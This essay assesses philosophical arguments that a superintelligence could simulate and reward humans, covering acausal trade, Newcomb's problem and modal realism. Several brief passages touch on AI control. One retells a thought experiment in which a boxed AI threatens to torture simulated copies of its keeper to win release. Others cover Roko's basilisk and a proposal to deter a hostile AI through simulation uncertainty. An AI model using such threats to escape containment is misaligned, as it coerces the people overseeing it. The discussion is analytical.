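# When to believe that a superintelligence could simulate or reward humans: acausal and modal arguments assessed

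## What is claimed, and the ideas the claims use

A small body of writing in philosophy, in physics and on the internet concerns whether a superintelligence, an agent far better than any human at nearly every intellectual task, could simulate humans on a computer and reward them. Some writers place the superintelligence in the distant future of our universe, while others place it beyond the reach of any signal from Earth or in another possible world. Their arguments use ideas from cosmology, metaphysics, the philosophy of mind and decision theory, which is the study of how a rational agent should choose.

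In its simplest form, the claim is that if you behave well, a superintelligence you will never meet will recreate you in a simulation when you die and treat you well there. The blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander (2018) sets it out in full in *The Hour I First Believed*. He supposes that civilisations in many universes build superintelligences, which calculate what the others are like and strike bargains without communicating. The bargains end in a merger in which every member adopts one common set of values, which Alexander identifies with the moral law. The merged being cannot affect our universe, but it can model what happens here, and it may start simulating a deserving person at the moment of death, so that the person's experience continues inside the simulation.

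Alexander published the essay on April Fools' Day and noted at the start that the date let him say he was kidding. Other people have seriously defended several of its steps, so the joke is little reason to dismiss the argument.

### Four claims in one promise

The promise contains four claims, and each asks for more than the one before it:

1. A superintelligence could simulate human beings.
2. Some superintelligence does simulate human beings.
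3. It rewards the people it simulates, or some of them.
4. You have a reason to act differently because of this.

Someone may accept that a superintelligence could simulate people but doubt that one exists, or that it would spend its energy this way. Simulating humans also doesn't have to involve rewarding them. Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, proposes that a successful future civilisation simulate many societies on the verge of building advanced AI and watch what each AI does after it seizes power. If an AI leaves the humans alone, the civilisation rewards the AI, rather than the simulated humans, with ten planets in the real universe.

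A reward can also exist without giving anyone a reason to act. In *The Physics of Immortality*, the physicist Frank Tipler (1994) argues that a being in the far future will resurrect everyone who has ever lived. If everyone is resurrected, nothing a person does can earn or forfeit resurrection. The prospect could give people a reason to behave well only if their conduct affected how they fared afterwards (Tipler does devote part of a chapter to hell and purgatory).

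People usually express doubt about such claims as a credence, a degree of belief from 0 to 1. A being that rewards simulated humans must simulate them, and must be able to, so credence that it rewards them cannot be higher than credence that it simulates them, or that it could. For illustration, a person who gives 0.5 to the ability, 0.1 to its use if the ability exists, and 0.1 to reward if the simulations exist should give the whole chain 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.005. A reason to act depends on the stakes as well as on credence, so it need not weaken in the same way. People insure their houses against fires that they think very unlikely, for example. A small credence in a large reward might therefore still be a reason to behave well, provided that behaving well has some bearing on who gets the reward.

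### Where the superintelligence is

That bearing depends on how the superintelligence stands to us, and there are three settings to keep apart.

In the causal setting, either we can affect the superintelligence or it can affect us. Tipler's theory is an example. He expects the universe to last at least another 100 billion years and finally to collapse to a single point, the Omega Point, with intelligent life steering the collapse so as to survive it. Near the end, he argues, life commands enough computing power to run a complete copy of the visible universe's past, people included. We are in that being's past. What we do now can reach it by ordinary cause and effect, as the acts of the dead reach historians. (Astronomers have since found that the expansion of the universe is speeding up, which counts against a collapse.)

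In the acausal setting, neither side can influence the other, but each can reason about the other. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2024), in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, supposes that there is a "cosmic host", an entity or group of entities whose preferences dominate at the largest scale. If intelligent life is sparse, some regions lie outside the host's physical reach, and ours may be one of them. The host might still affect what happens there by doing things in places it controls that matter to people in places it does not, and by basing what it does on its model of how those people behave. If they realise this and adjust their conduct, the host gets some of what it wanted. This kind of exchange is called acausal trade, in which agents who cannot communicate each act on a prediction of what the other will do.

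The modal setting is named after modality, philosophers' term for possibility and necessity. A possible world is a complete way that things could have been. For example, there is a possible world in which the dinosaurs never died out. Most philosophers treat possible worlds as something like descriptions, and a reward that exists only in a description benefits nobody. The claim therefore requires the much stronger view that other worlds are as real as this one. Alexander takes his version of this view from the physicist Max Tegmark's proposal that every mathematical structure exists as a universe, and adds that simpler universes exist "more", in some sense, than complicated ones.

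If we grant that merely possible worlds are real, reasoning about their inhabitants looks much like reasoning about a host beyond the horizon, and Alexander uses acausal trade for both. The two cases differ in what could count as evidence. Bostrom can appeal to astronomy. If space is flat or open, looks the same everywhere on large scales and has a simple shape, then it is infinite and contains infinitely many advanced civilisations. No astronomical observation bears as directly on whether merely possible worlds are real.

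### Finite minds and simulated people

A finite superintelligence has limited memory, energy and time, so it can carry out only a limited number of computing steps. Writers on this subject often drop the limit. In Tipler's theory, as a review in the London Review of Books describes it, information processing becomes infinite at the Omega Point. Alexander begins with superintelligences that model the X simplest universes, leaving X unspecified, but a few paragraphs later he says the merged being can simulate all possible universes. The difference matters because a finite being, unlike an infinite one, must decide whom to simulate and in how much detail. It must also somehow pick you out from the enormous number of people it could describe.

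Here, a simulation is a computation that reproduces a person or a world in enough detail that, on some views, the simulated person has experiences. Tipler regards the human soul as a program that runs on the brain, so he thinks a computer that runs the program again brings the person back. A reader who rejects that premise can accept every claim about the superintelligence's abilities and still think that nobody in its simulations has experiences or could enjoy a reward. Bostrom also allows for simulations in which the simulator does not compute every apparent person in enough detail to give them an inner life.

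Simulations can also leave a person uncertain which person he is. Alexander retells a thought experiment by the researcher Stuart Armstrong, in which a boxed AI asks its keeper to release it. The AI says that five minutes ago it made a million conscious copies of him, that each copy is now hearing this same message, and that it will torture the copies unless he lets it out. If the keeper believes this and spreads his credence evenly over the million and one people in his position, his credence that he is the original is only 1 in 1,000,001. This is a self-locating credence, a degree of belief about which person one is. He may have this uncertainty even if he knows everything about what the world contains. Philosophers dispute whether he should spread his credence evenly. Alexander also describes a kinder use of simulated copies, as the means by which the merged being could collect people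 from universes it cannot reach.

### Newcomb's problem

Even if a superintelligence that we cannot affect rewards good behaviour, our behaviour cannot cause the reward. Philosophers have argued about a simpler case with the same structure since 1969, when Robert Nozick published a puzzle he named after the physicist William Newcomb.

A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box stands beside it. You may take only the opaque box or both boxes. A predictor has already guessed your choice. It put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected you to take only that box, and left it empty if it expected you to take both. You know all this, and that the predictor is right 99% of the time, whichever choice people make.

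| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| You take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

On evidential decision theory, the rational act is the one that would be the best news. Arbital's *Newcomb's Problem* puts the rule in everyday terms: imagine learning that you had made each choice, ask what you would then believe about the world, and pick the choice that makes for the happiest discovery. Formally, the evidential theorist weights each outcome by the probability of the state given the act:

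- One box: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = $990,000.
- Two boxes: 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,001,000 = $11,000.

So the evidential theorist takes one box. With these payoffs, the sum for one box is larger whenever the predictor is more than 50.05% accurate, which is barely better than chance.

On causal decision theory, what counts is the difference that the act makes. The money is already in the box or it is not, and your hand cannot change that. The causal theorist therefore uses a single probability, p, for the million being there, and keeps it the same for both acts:

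- One box: 1,000,000 × p.
- Two boxes: 1,001,000 × p + 1,000 × (1 − p) = 1,000,000 × p + 1,000.

Taking both boxes yields exactly $1,000 more on average than taking one, whatever p is. At p = 0.5, for instance, the averages are $501,000 for two boxes and $500,000 for one. Allan Gibbard and William Harper compared the two theories in 1978. They distinguished an act's value as news from its usefulness in reaching one's goals, and held that only usefulness should guide choice.

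The main argument for taking one box is that people who do so end up richer. Causal theorists reply, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* recounts, that the set-up rewards irrational people, and that someone who wins the million would still have had $1,000 more by taking both boxes. They can also accept that it would be wise to become a one-boxer beforehand, since the predictor will respond to the sort of person you are, and still hold that taking one box is a mistake when you choose.

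In the claims about simulated reward, the pleasant afterlife takes the place of the million, and whatever a person would gain by behaving badly takes the place of the $1,000. If the superintelligence lies in our future, it can learn how we behaved and respond, so good behaviour can help to cause the reward and the two theories need not disagree. If nothing we do can affect it, an evidential theorist still has a reason to behave well, so long as behaving well is good evidence of a reward, but a causal theorist sees none. The advice to become a one-boxer in advance does not help her either, because it assumes a predictor that will examine her later, and a being in another universe models her without ever receiving anything from her.

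She may also give some credence to already being in a simulation. If she is in one, the simulator is watching her, and her actions can cause what it does next. Matolcsi prefers to describe his own proposal this way and thinks that talk of acausal trade makes it easier to get confused, although he considers the two descriptions basically equivalent.

### Cooperation between two copies

A trade needs two parties who each give something up, whereas Newcomb's problem has one chooser and one predictor. The standard two-party case is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose once, at the same time, whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get 3 points each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0.

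Suppose the players are two copies of one computer program, in separate rooms, with the same inputs, no random element and no way to communicate. Both copies always give the same output, so the results 5–0 and 0–5 cannot occur, and the copies get either 3 points each or 1 point each. An evidential theorist who writes the program makes it cooperate, because 3 points is more than 1. A causal theorist in the position of one copy reasons that the other copy's move does not depend on hers. If she assigns probability p to the other copy cooperating, she expects 3p points from cooperating and 5p + (1 − p) = 4p + 1 from defecting. The second is always larger, so she defects. David Lewis, a causal theorist, pointed out in 1979 that a Prisoner's Dilemma between people who think alike is a Newcomb problem for each of them.

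The reasoning can also apply to agents who are somewhat different from one another rather than exact copies. In *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, Caspar Oesterheld adapts a game that the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter described in 1983. Twenty people, whom the organiser has picked because they reason alike, each send in one letter without conferring. Sending "C" gives every other participant $2, while sending "D" gives the sender $5. Each player gets 19 × $2 = $38 if everyone sends "C", but only $5 if everyone sends "D". Yet whatever the others do, each player gets $5 more by sending "D". Hofstadter used the name superrationality for the policy of cooperating because similar reasoners will probably do the same.

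If my sending "C" raises the probability that each of the 19 others sends "C" by r, I gain 19 × 2 × r = 38r dollars in expectation and give up 5 dollars. By evidential reasoning, cooperating is better if the others are similar enough to me that r exceeds 5/38, or about 13 percentage points. But r measures only what my choice adds to what I already know about the others, and in daily life I usually know enough about people that my choice adds very little. Oesterheld accepts this, and it is one of his reasons for applying the idea to agents in distant parts of the universe, about whom we have hardly any other evidence.

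In Alexander's version of acausal trade, the players rely on prediction instead of similarity. Each has a perfect simulation of the other's brain and can use it to check that the other will keep the bargain. A human who hopes to trade with a superintelligence has no such simulation of it, and is not much like it either. The example of the two programs shows that cooperation without contact is rational for some agents, on some theories of rational choice, but it doesn't establish whether humans are among those agents.

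### How the ideas came together

The decision theory and the metaphysics developed separately. In *On the Plurality of Worlds* (1986), Lewis defended modal realism, the thesis that for every way a world could be, there is a concrete world that is that way. The book is not about superintelligence, but a claim in the modal setting depends on something like modal realism.

Tipler sketched the Omega Point in an article in *Zygon*, a journal of religion and science, before his 1994 book made it widely known. He presented it as a physical theory with four testable predictions, and wrote that he had begun his career as a convinced atheist. Bostrom dropped the theology in his 2003 simulation argument and gave reasons to take seriously the idea that people like us might already be simulated.

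The next idea is to use simulation as an incentive. Humans might induce a hostile AI to spare them by giving it grounds to suspect that it is in a simulation and that its behaviour there will have consequences. Matolcsi traces this idea to Rolf Nelson, who raised it in 2007 on SL4, an internet forum about advanced AI. In Matolcsi's version, the AI gives up one planet if its world is real and gains ten if it is simulated. An AI that cares only about how many planets it controls, and that would otherwise get nothing in the simulated case, should accept the trade if it assigns a probability above 1 in 11 to being simulated.

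In 2010 Roko, a user of the web forum LessWrong, applied the incentive to humans as a threat, in which a future superintelligence punishes people who knew of it and did not help create it. This became known as Roko's basilisk. Alexander called his 2018 essay a sort of version of it, except that his merged being asks people only to be good, which they ought to be anyway.

Bostrom's 2024 draft paper is the most cautious of these works about what humans stand to gain. He thinks that a cosmic host probably exists and that we may have both moral and self-interested reasons to respect its norms. He does not promise an afterlife, but he observes that if our world is a simulation, the lives of people who have died in it might well be able to continue. He concedes that we often do not know what the host's norms would require of us. A later post, *What can we say about the cosmic host*, takes up this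 weakness and asks whether the idea is mostly unfalsifiable, given how much it assumes about the motives of advanced AI and aliens and about whether their thinking would converge.

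## Breaking a claim into conditions that can be checked

A claim that assumes so much about beings nobody can observe is hard to confirm or refute as a whole. Its parts are easier to examine because several depend on more familiar questions about computation, consciousness or bargaining. Alexander's essay is a good source of these parts because it makes most of its steps explicit.

### Alexander's argument in seven premises

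The argument of *The Hour I First Believed* depends on seven premises. The brackets show whether Alexander argues for each one or only assumes it.

1. Every coherent mathematical object exists as a universe, and simpler universes exist more (assumed).
2. In each universe, life gives rise to a superintelligence that takes complete control (assumed).
3. These superintelligences can work out from first principles what other universes contain, including one another (assumed).
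4. They do better by merging their values than by staying apart (argued).
5. The merged values give every member equal weight, and so amount to the moral law (argued in part).
6. The merged being has reasons to help humans who do its will in places it cannot reach (argued).
7. It can help them by simulating copies of them as they die, and their lives continue in the copies (argued, from an assumption about consciousness).

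The assumptions that Alexander doesn't argue for come first, so everything he does argue for depends on them. He has since argued for the multiverse in *Tegmark's Mathematical Universe Defeats Most Proofs Of God's Existence* (Alexander, 2025), saying that it would explain, without God, why anything exists and why the constants of physics suit life, though he admits that he cannot define simplicity objectively. His premise about life is too strong as worded, since many mathematical objects are surely too simple to contain life. The argument needs only that a great many universes produce a superintelligence.

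Alexander argues for the merger with an example in which an AI from Earth that wants to turn everything into paperclips meets an AI from the Andromeda galaxy that wants thumbtacks. Both calculate that Earth's AI has a 60% chance of winning a war. War would waste resources, so both rewrite themselves to pursue paperclips and thumbtacks in a 60–40 mix. Merging is also better than dividing the territory, because each resource can go to whichever product it suits better.

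Part of this reasoning fails when the two are in different universes. They cannot fight, so there is no war to avoid and no chance of victory on which to base the proportions. They could still gain from trade, but only a being that cares what happens in other universes would benefit. If an AI wants paperclips only in its own universe, a star that someone else turns into paperclips elsewhere is worth nothing to it. Alexander's claim that joining the pact will always be better, even from a selfish point of view, is therefore false for such an AI.

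Alexander uses a puzzle called counterfactual mugging to get from a pact to the moral law. God tosses a coin. On heads he asks you for $5, and on tails he gives you $1,000,000, but only if he predicts that you would have paid on heads. The coin has landed heads. Paying now gains you nothing, but before the toss the policy of paying was worth 0.5 × 1,000,000 − 0.5 × 5 = $499,997.50 on average, so anyone designing an AI would want it to pay. Alexander suggests that powerful superintelligences might reason the same way about the possibility that they could have been weak, and so give weak members more than their strength would get them. The pact would then maximise the total utility of everyone willing to join, which a utilitarian would recognise as the moral law.

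He says only that they "might" reason this way, but then assumes they do. The assumption matters because, as one commenter on the essay pointed out, hardly any ethical system gives people's interests more weight for being powerful, so without the equal weighting the pact is a bargain among the strong. Another commenter, Peter Gerdes, objected that satisfying everyone's goals is not the same as making everyone's life go well. If some being's goal were to torture itself, the pact would help it do so.

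Alexander gives three reasons why the merged being would care about humans. Some of its members had altruistic creators. Humans may one day build a new member, which would want its makers to have been treated kindly. And humans who do the being's will could count as provisional members, to whom it owes something in return. Only the third reason makes the being's help depend on how humans behave.

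The argument about copies depends on a theory of consciousness that Alexander explained in replies to commenters. He thinks only patterns of information flow can be conscious, so the same pattern running in two places is one consciousness in two locations. On this view, if a superintelligence runs a thousand copies of you and then changes what they experience, most of your consciousness goes with them. A commenter pointed out that if identical copies are a single consciousness, it is unclear why running a thousand of them should move more of you into the simulation than running one.

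### Heinen's critique

*Universes Out of Sync* (Heinen, 2022) replies to the essay and argues that acausal trade between universes is impossible whether the simulations are perfect or imperfect. It was published in *Prokopton*, an undergraduate philosophy journal.

Alexander first considers perfect simulations. A perfect simulation of a universe would be qualitatively identical to the original, so it would be a real universe. He holds that real universes cannot communicate, so a superintelligence could not observe its own perfect simulation and would have nothing to base a trade on.

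This argument treats two universes of the same kind as if they must be causally cut off from each other. If one of two identical copies of a novel is at the bottom of the sea, the copy on a desk is still readable. Similarly, the isolation of Alexander's universes is a relation between them and doesn't depend on what each is like inside. A simulation runs on hardware in the host's own universe, and the host can read the hardware's memory without altering it. Heinen could insist that a perfect copy must be as isolated as the original, but a trader needs to copy only what happens inside the other universe. The reply therefore succeeds, and Heinen's premise that a perfect simulation is real even helps Alexander, who needs simulated people to be real enough to enjoy a reward.

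Heinen also says that events in the simulation would influence the host and change what it would otherwise have done. This objection is closer to a real difficulty. If superintelligence A acts on what it learns from simulating B, a perfect simulation of A must include A's simulation of B. But B is also simulating A, so each simulation contains another without end, and no finite computer can run them all.

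Gerdes showed that the trouble is logical as well as practical. Suppose A's policy is to do the opposite of what it predicts B will do, and B's is to do the same as it predicts A will do. The two predictions cannot both be right, because if B predicts A correctly, they make the same choice, and A must have predicted B wrongly. Another commenter replied that agents can avoid the loop by looking for proofs instead of running simulations. Each cooperates if it finds a proof, below some fixed length, that the other will cooperate, and otherwise defects. The search always ends, and some pairs of agents cooperate. This may make bargains possible between certain superintelligences, but it does not show that every superintelligence could join the same one.

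Heinen's case against imperfect simulations is harder to answer. Even a slight error would make a simulation diverge from the original, and the difference would grow over time. An error of one part in a trillion that doubles at every step is as large as the original quantity after 40 steps. The superintelligence could not detect or correct the error because it cannot observe the other universe.

Alexander could answer that some universes can be computed exactly. He uses the example of Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. A computer with the rules and the starting pattern can reproduce the grid's whole history without error. But to do this for our universe, a superintelligence would have to identify precisely the right laws and starting conditions, and have enough memory to represent every detail. If the laws involve chance, it would get a range of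 possible histories and no indication of which is ours.

He could also say that trade doesn't require perfect simulation. I can predict that a strong chess program will beat a beginner without being able to predict a single move. Perhaps a superintelligence could similarly predict that another will keep a bargain while knowing little else about it. That seems plausible for trade between superintelligences, but rewarding an individual human takes much more detail, so drift is a bigger problem for the promise to humans than for the pact itself. A simulation of Earth that diverges from real history in the nineteenth century probably contains nobody with your parents, and even a close likeness of you may have behaved differently.

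Heinen adds that simple superintelligences could simulate complicated ones only with a time lag, so the pact would need an agreed ceiling on complexity. The members could agree on a ceiling only by trading, and in his view they cannot trade until they have one. This objection is less convincing, because separate universes share no clock, so a slow simulation cannot be late. The members also don't need to agree on a ceiling, because superintelligences that cannot model each other can simply not trade with each other. The result would probably be several pacts instead of one. A commenter who claims the simulation idea as his own, evidently Armstrong, made the similar point that there may be many networks of acausal trade, with humans in only one. Having several pacts would still damage Alexander's argument, because he identifies his merged being with the moral law on the ground that it includes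 everyone.

Heinen's last objection is that the mathematical multiverse treats consciousness as mathematics, although nobody understands consciousness. This is more a reason for doubt than a refutation. It applies to two separate claims, that such universes exist and that anybody in them has experiences, and a person could accept one and reject the other.

### The six conditions

We can separate these questions by listing the conditions the promise requires and leaving out those that only Alexander's argument for it requires. The promise doesn't require a merger, for instance, because a single superintelligence could reward people by itself. Six conditions remain. For each one, the last column of the table gives a situation in which the condition fails and therefore the promise fails too.

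| Condition | What must be true | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | There is such a superintelligence, and it is real enough for its acts to benefit someone | Ours is the only universe, and life here dies out too soon |
| Capacity | It has the computing power and the information to simulate particular humans | It knows that humans existed but cannot work out which ones |
| Subject | The simulated person has experiences, and is you or someone whose fate matters to you as your own does | It produces a perfect likeness that feels nothing |
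| Location | You are in one of its simulations, or will be | It simulates other people and never you |
| Motive | It has a reason to spend resources on rewarding humans | It studies simulated humans and then switches them off |
| Terms | The reward depends on conduct, and you can tell what conduct | It rewards something that no human could guess |

Alexander's claims that there is a multiverse and that superintelligences arise in it fall under the existence condition, and his claim that they can model one another falls under capacity. His account of the copies has to meet both the subject and location conditions. The location condition also allows for the possibility, which he raises near the end, that we may already be in one of the being's simulations. The merger and the three reasons for helping humans are meant to supply a motive.

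People already know roughly how to please the merged being if it wants what the moral law requires, but they have no such guide if its values are anything else. A commenter suggested that odd religious rules might reflect the unusual tastes of some of the being's members. Alexander replied that he had thought of this, but could see no way for the being to communicate its values to our universe, so any match with our beliefs would be a coincidence.

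Even if all six hold, a causal decision theorist will still ask whether her conduct helps to bring the reward about.

### Multiplying the conditions

The credences in the six conditions multiply, as they did for the shorter chain of claims in Alexander's promise, with each credence assuming that the earlier conditions hold. Someone who gives each condition a credence of 0.5 should therefore give the whole promise a credence of 0.5⁶ = 1/64, or about 0.016.

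The rule is a theorem of probability, but people can still go badly wrong in applying it. In August 2015 Nate Silver put Donald Trump's chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination at about 2%. He had divided the contest into six stages and given Trump a 1 in 2 chance of surviving each. Hot Air's *Donald Trump's six stages of doom* (2015) reproduces part of his article. Trump won the nomination, and Business Insider's *NATE SILVER* quotes Silver's admission that "we basically got the Republican race wrong".

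One surprise does not prove a forecast wrong, since events with a 2% chance sometimes happen, but Silver's method was still flawed. *A lesson in the errors of statistical thinking*, from NECSI, a research institute that studies complex systems, objects that he treated the stages as independent, like six coin tosses. A candidate who survives three stages has shown that he is stronger than people thought, so his chances in the fourth should go up. NECSI also notes that every candidate faces difficulties. If twenty candidates each had to win six coin tosses, their chances would add up to only 31%, although somebody has to be the nominee.

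The same mistake is easy to make with simulated reward. Imagine a woman who is torn between two outlooks. On one of them, minds and universes are computations and superintelligences trade freely, and each condition has a 0.9 chance of holding. On the other, each has a 0.1 chance. She gives each outlook a credence of 0.5 and, to keep the sum simple, treats the conditions as independent within each outlook. If you ask her about any single condition, she will correctly answer 0.5. If she then multiplies her six answers she gets 0.016, but her credence in all six together should be

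0.5 × 0.9⁶ + 0.5 × 0.1⁶ ≈ 0.27,

which is 17 times as high. Her error is to use 0.5 every time. Supposing that the first condition holds is a reason to favour the first outlook, so her credence in the second condition should rise to 0.82, and for the later ones it should be about 0.9.

Dependence between conditions can also lower the overall probability. A larger multiverse makes it more likely that some superintelligence with enough computing power exists. But it probably also contains superintelligences that want very different things from us, which makes the terms harder to know. Someone who gives knowing the terms a probability of 0.5 on its own might lower that to 0.05 after supposing that every mathematical universe exists, which would cut the product to a tenth.

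The calculation also misleads by leaving out alternative routes to a reward. Multiplying the conditions in Alexander's story gives the probability of that story alone, but a reward might also come from a being in our own future, like Tipler's, or from Bostrom's cosmic host. If three independent routes each have a probability of 0.016, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (1 − 0.016)³, or about 0.047. But these routes are not independent, because all of them need a simulated person to have experiences. Someone who gives that condition a probability of 0.5 cannot get above 0.5 by adding more such routes. Extra routes may also conflict as reasons for action. Adding a being that rewards cruelty to one that rewards kindness makes it more likely that somebody gets a reward, but it weakens the reason to be kind.

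Errors in the individual probabilities also compound. If the true probability at each of the six stages is 0.7 and a cautious person writes 0.5, the product is 0.016 instead of 0.118. Writers on forecasting call this the multiple-stage fallacy, and the Effective Altruism Forum post *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* warns that listing alternative routes can produce the opposite error. Someone who wants a particular answer can therefore lower the estimate by adding stages or raise it by adding routes.

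Kaufman, in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, defends the method despite these problems because it makes people think through the steps. He adds that businesses use it with fair success to estimate how many potential customers will get through each stage and finally buy. But those businesses can count the customers at every stage, and nobody has such counts for superintelligences, so his defence supports listing the conditions more than it supports trusting the product of their probabilities.

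The whole promise can't be more likely than its least likely condition, no matter how the conditions depend on one another. Someone who gives the terms a credence of 0.01, allowing for every superintelligence that might set them, should give the whole promise no more than 0.01, even if she has no idea how likely the other five conditions are.

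## Does the superintelligence exist? Modal realism and multiverses

The existence condition is easy to meet if modal realism, the view that everything possible is real, is true. A superintelligence that rewards simulated humans would then exist as long as such a being is possible, whether or not anyone near us ever builds one. *On the Plurality of Worlds* (Lewis, 1986) is the fullest defence of modal realism.

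### What Lewis's worlds are like

According to Lewis's modal realism, every possible world is an entire universe. Phillip Bricker's *David Lewis* gives the example of worlds where donkeys talk. These donkeys are animals as solid as any donkey here, not ideas or characters in stories.

Two things belong to the same world if they are any distance apart in space or time. Things in different worlds have no position in space or time relative to each other, and nothing in one world causes anything in another. This precisely distinguishes the acausal setting from the modal one. Bostrom's cosmic host belongs to our world even if it is too far away for its light ever to reach us, whereas a superintelligence in another of Lewis's worlds does not.

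Lewis treats "actual" as an indexical, a word like "here" whose reference depends on who is speaking. When you call something actual, you mean that it is part of your world, and a woman in another world who calls her surroundings actual is just as right. Lewis argues that if actuality were instead a special property of one world, people in every other world would have the same evidence that their world had it, so we could never know that ours did. On his account, you know that you are actual as trivially as you know that you are here. But this tells you very little about your situation, because a conscious person simulated in another world would also be right to call herself actual.

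On Lewis's modal realism, each person exists in only one world. You could have been a plumber because some other world contains a plumber who resembles you more closely than anyone else there does. Lewis calls this person your counterpart and says that he is not really you. If a superintelligence in another world simulates and rewards your counterpart, then on Lewis's theory you could have been rewarded. It doesn't follow that you are rewarded, just as the plumber's existence doesn't make you a plumber. Someone who thinks the simulated person is you needs a theory of personal identity to support this, and modal realism does not supply one.

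Lewis uses a principle of recombination to say which worlds there are. Any two things, even from different worlds, have exact duplicates that exist side by side in some world, and each has a duplicate that exists somewhere without the other. If dragons are possible and unicorns are possible, some world contains both. The principle also implies that if a superintelligence is a machine made of ordinary particles, some world contains one, because it is a rearrangement of the sorts of things that exist here. This argument assumes that intelligence depends only on how particles are arranged. Bricker notices a similar weakness in the recombination argument for flying pigs, since we are more confident that pigs could fly than that being a pig is a matter of genes or atoms.

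Recombination needs a limit, however, because Peter Forrest and David Armstrong showed in 1984 that it leads to a contradiction without one. *Possible Worlds I* (2009) explains why by counting electrons. Suppose that one enormous world contained separate duplicates of all the worlds, and that it had k electrons, where k is more than 1. These electrons form 2ᵏ − 1 different groups of one or more, and for each group there is a world that contains duplicates of those electrons and no others. The enormous world must contain a duplicate of each of these worlds, so it has at least 2ᵏ − 1 electrons, which is more than k. Lewis's solution is that things can be combined only if some possible spacetime is big enough to hold them. Recombination therefore doesn't guarantee that there are superintelligences of unlimited size.

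The principle also leaves out some possibilities. *Plenitude and Recombination* (Wilson, 2021) quotes letters in which Lewis admits that rearranging familiar things never produces really alien kinds of things. This gap matters little here, since a superintelligence could be made of familiar things.

### The argument from usefulness

Lewis believes in these worlds mainly because they are useful in philosophy. They let philosophers restate claims about possibility and necessity using "some" and "every", whose logic we already understand. For example, "there could be blue swans" becomes "some world contains blue swans", and "necessarily, all swans are birds" becomes "in every world, all swans are birds". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Lewis, philosophers can also use worlds to explain what would have happened if things had gone differently, what people's beliefs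 and sentences mean, and what properties are. Lewis compares this with mathematics, where sets are worth believing in because mathematicians can build so much out of them.

The argument assumes that a simpler and more unified theory is more likely to be true. Bricker remarks that Lewis notes this controversial assumption but never questions it. Lewis also has to show that no theory that posits less would have the same benefits, and most philosophers who use possible worlds think one would. They believe in one concrete universe and many abstract representations of how it might have been. On one version, a possible world is a set of sentences that could all be true together and that jointly settle every question. A superintelligence that exists only according to such a set is merely described, so it can't reward anyone.

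Lewis objects that the rules of formal logic don't determine which sentences could be true together. "Some bachelors are married" breaks no rule of formal logic, but it could not be true. People who believe in abstract worlds must therefore take some notion of possibility for granted, while Lewis hopes to explain possibility using only universes and their contents. He also objects that we cannot use our language to distinguish worlds that differ only in which alien properties they contain.

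These are real drawbacks, but they seem smaller than the drawback of believing in infinitely many universes. *The Multiverse*, a philosophical introduction to the subject, reports that almost no philosopher accepts modal realism, and that Lewis himself conceded that most of the benefits of possible worlds do not depend on it. His concession damages modal realism more than its unpopularity does, because if abstract worlds provide most of the benefits, those benefits are only weak evidence for concrete worlds, and a reward in another world requires a concrete one.

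It is also unclear whether concrete worlds would explain possibility even if they existed. *Possible Worlds I* gives the example of George W. Bush, who might have lost the 2000 election. A defeat suffered by someone similar in a disconnected universe seems as irrelevant to this possibility as defeats in other countries. Lewis replies that the other man's defeat is relevant because it is part of what Bush's possible defeat consists in. But that is what his theory claims, so anyone who doubts the theory will doubt the reply too.

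### How anyone could know about other worlds

We usually learn about distant things through their effects on us, as we learn about stars from their light. Nothing in Lewis's other worlds affects ours, which raises the question of how he could know what is in them.

Lewis replies that we know a great deal about numbers, which do not affect us either. Numbers are abstract and his worlds are concrete, but he thinks this difference doesn't matter. In his view, we need causal contact to learn facts that could have been otherwise, such as whether it is raining in Lima, but not to learn necessary truths, such as that 7 is prime. He counts the truth about which worlds exist as necessary.

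But why should it be a necessary truth that there is a universe with talking donkeys? What our own universe contains is not necessary, and we would normally say the same of any other. Lewis thinks the whole collection of worlds could not have been different, because what is possible consists in what the worlds contain. This is modal realism itself, so his reply depends on the theory he is defending. That may be acceptable if he only wants to show that modal realism is coherent, and Bricker says he was content with a standoff. It does not help someone still deciding whether to believe in other worlds, whose only positive reason so far is that they are useful.

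Even if she accepts Lewis's reply, she can learn only what exists somewhere. She knows that some world has a superintelligence that rewards kind people and another has one that rewards cruel people, because both beings are possible. She has not learned which is more common, or whether "more common" means anything here.

### People whose reasoning fails them

If every possible world is real, there are people who have had exactly the same experiences as you and for whom the sun will not rise tomorrow. Some philosophers have argued that a modal realist therefore cannot trust induction, which means inferring things we have not observed from things we have.

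Forrest gave a version of this argument in 1982. He imagined particles that ordinary matter produces but have no effect on anything. Scientists reject such particles as unnecessary. But for each world that looks like ours and lacks them, infinitely many others look the same and contain them in different numbers. Forrest concluded that a modal realist should think our world probably contains them.

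Gómez-Torrente (2022), in *Modal Realism and Anthropic Reasoning*, explains why Lewis thought this argument fails. Consider very simple worlds in which each point of space and time is either full or empty. The number of points is infinite, and the number of worlds is 2 raised to the power of that number, which is a larger infinity. Lewis saw no clear need for more worlds than this, even when their contents are more complicated. There are this many worlds with the idle particles and this many without them. Forrest's matching of one world to infinitely many doesn't establish which group is larger. We can likewise match each odd number to infinitely many even numbers of its own, although there are as many odd numbers as even ones.

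Members of one infinite set can be rarer than members of another, even when the two sets are the same size. Prime numbers, for example, make up a smaller and smaller share of the whole numbers as we count upwards. But this comparison depends on the order of the numbers, and nobody knows of a natural order for all possible worlds, or any other natural way to measure them. So Forrest can't say that most worlds contain idle particles, and Lewis can't say that few do. Lewis continued to trust ordinary scientific reasoning with what he called "confident hope".

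Simon Friederich revived the argument in 2021 without claiming that the unreliable worlds outnumber the others. He argues that if modal realism were true, people who can rely on induction should be typical, that is, a large majority of everyone in all the worlds. The theory does not give them a majority, so he rejects it. He makes the same argument about people who can rely on their memories.

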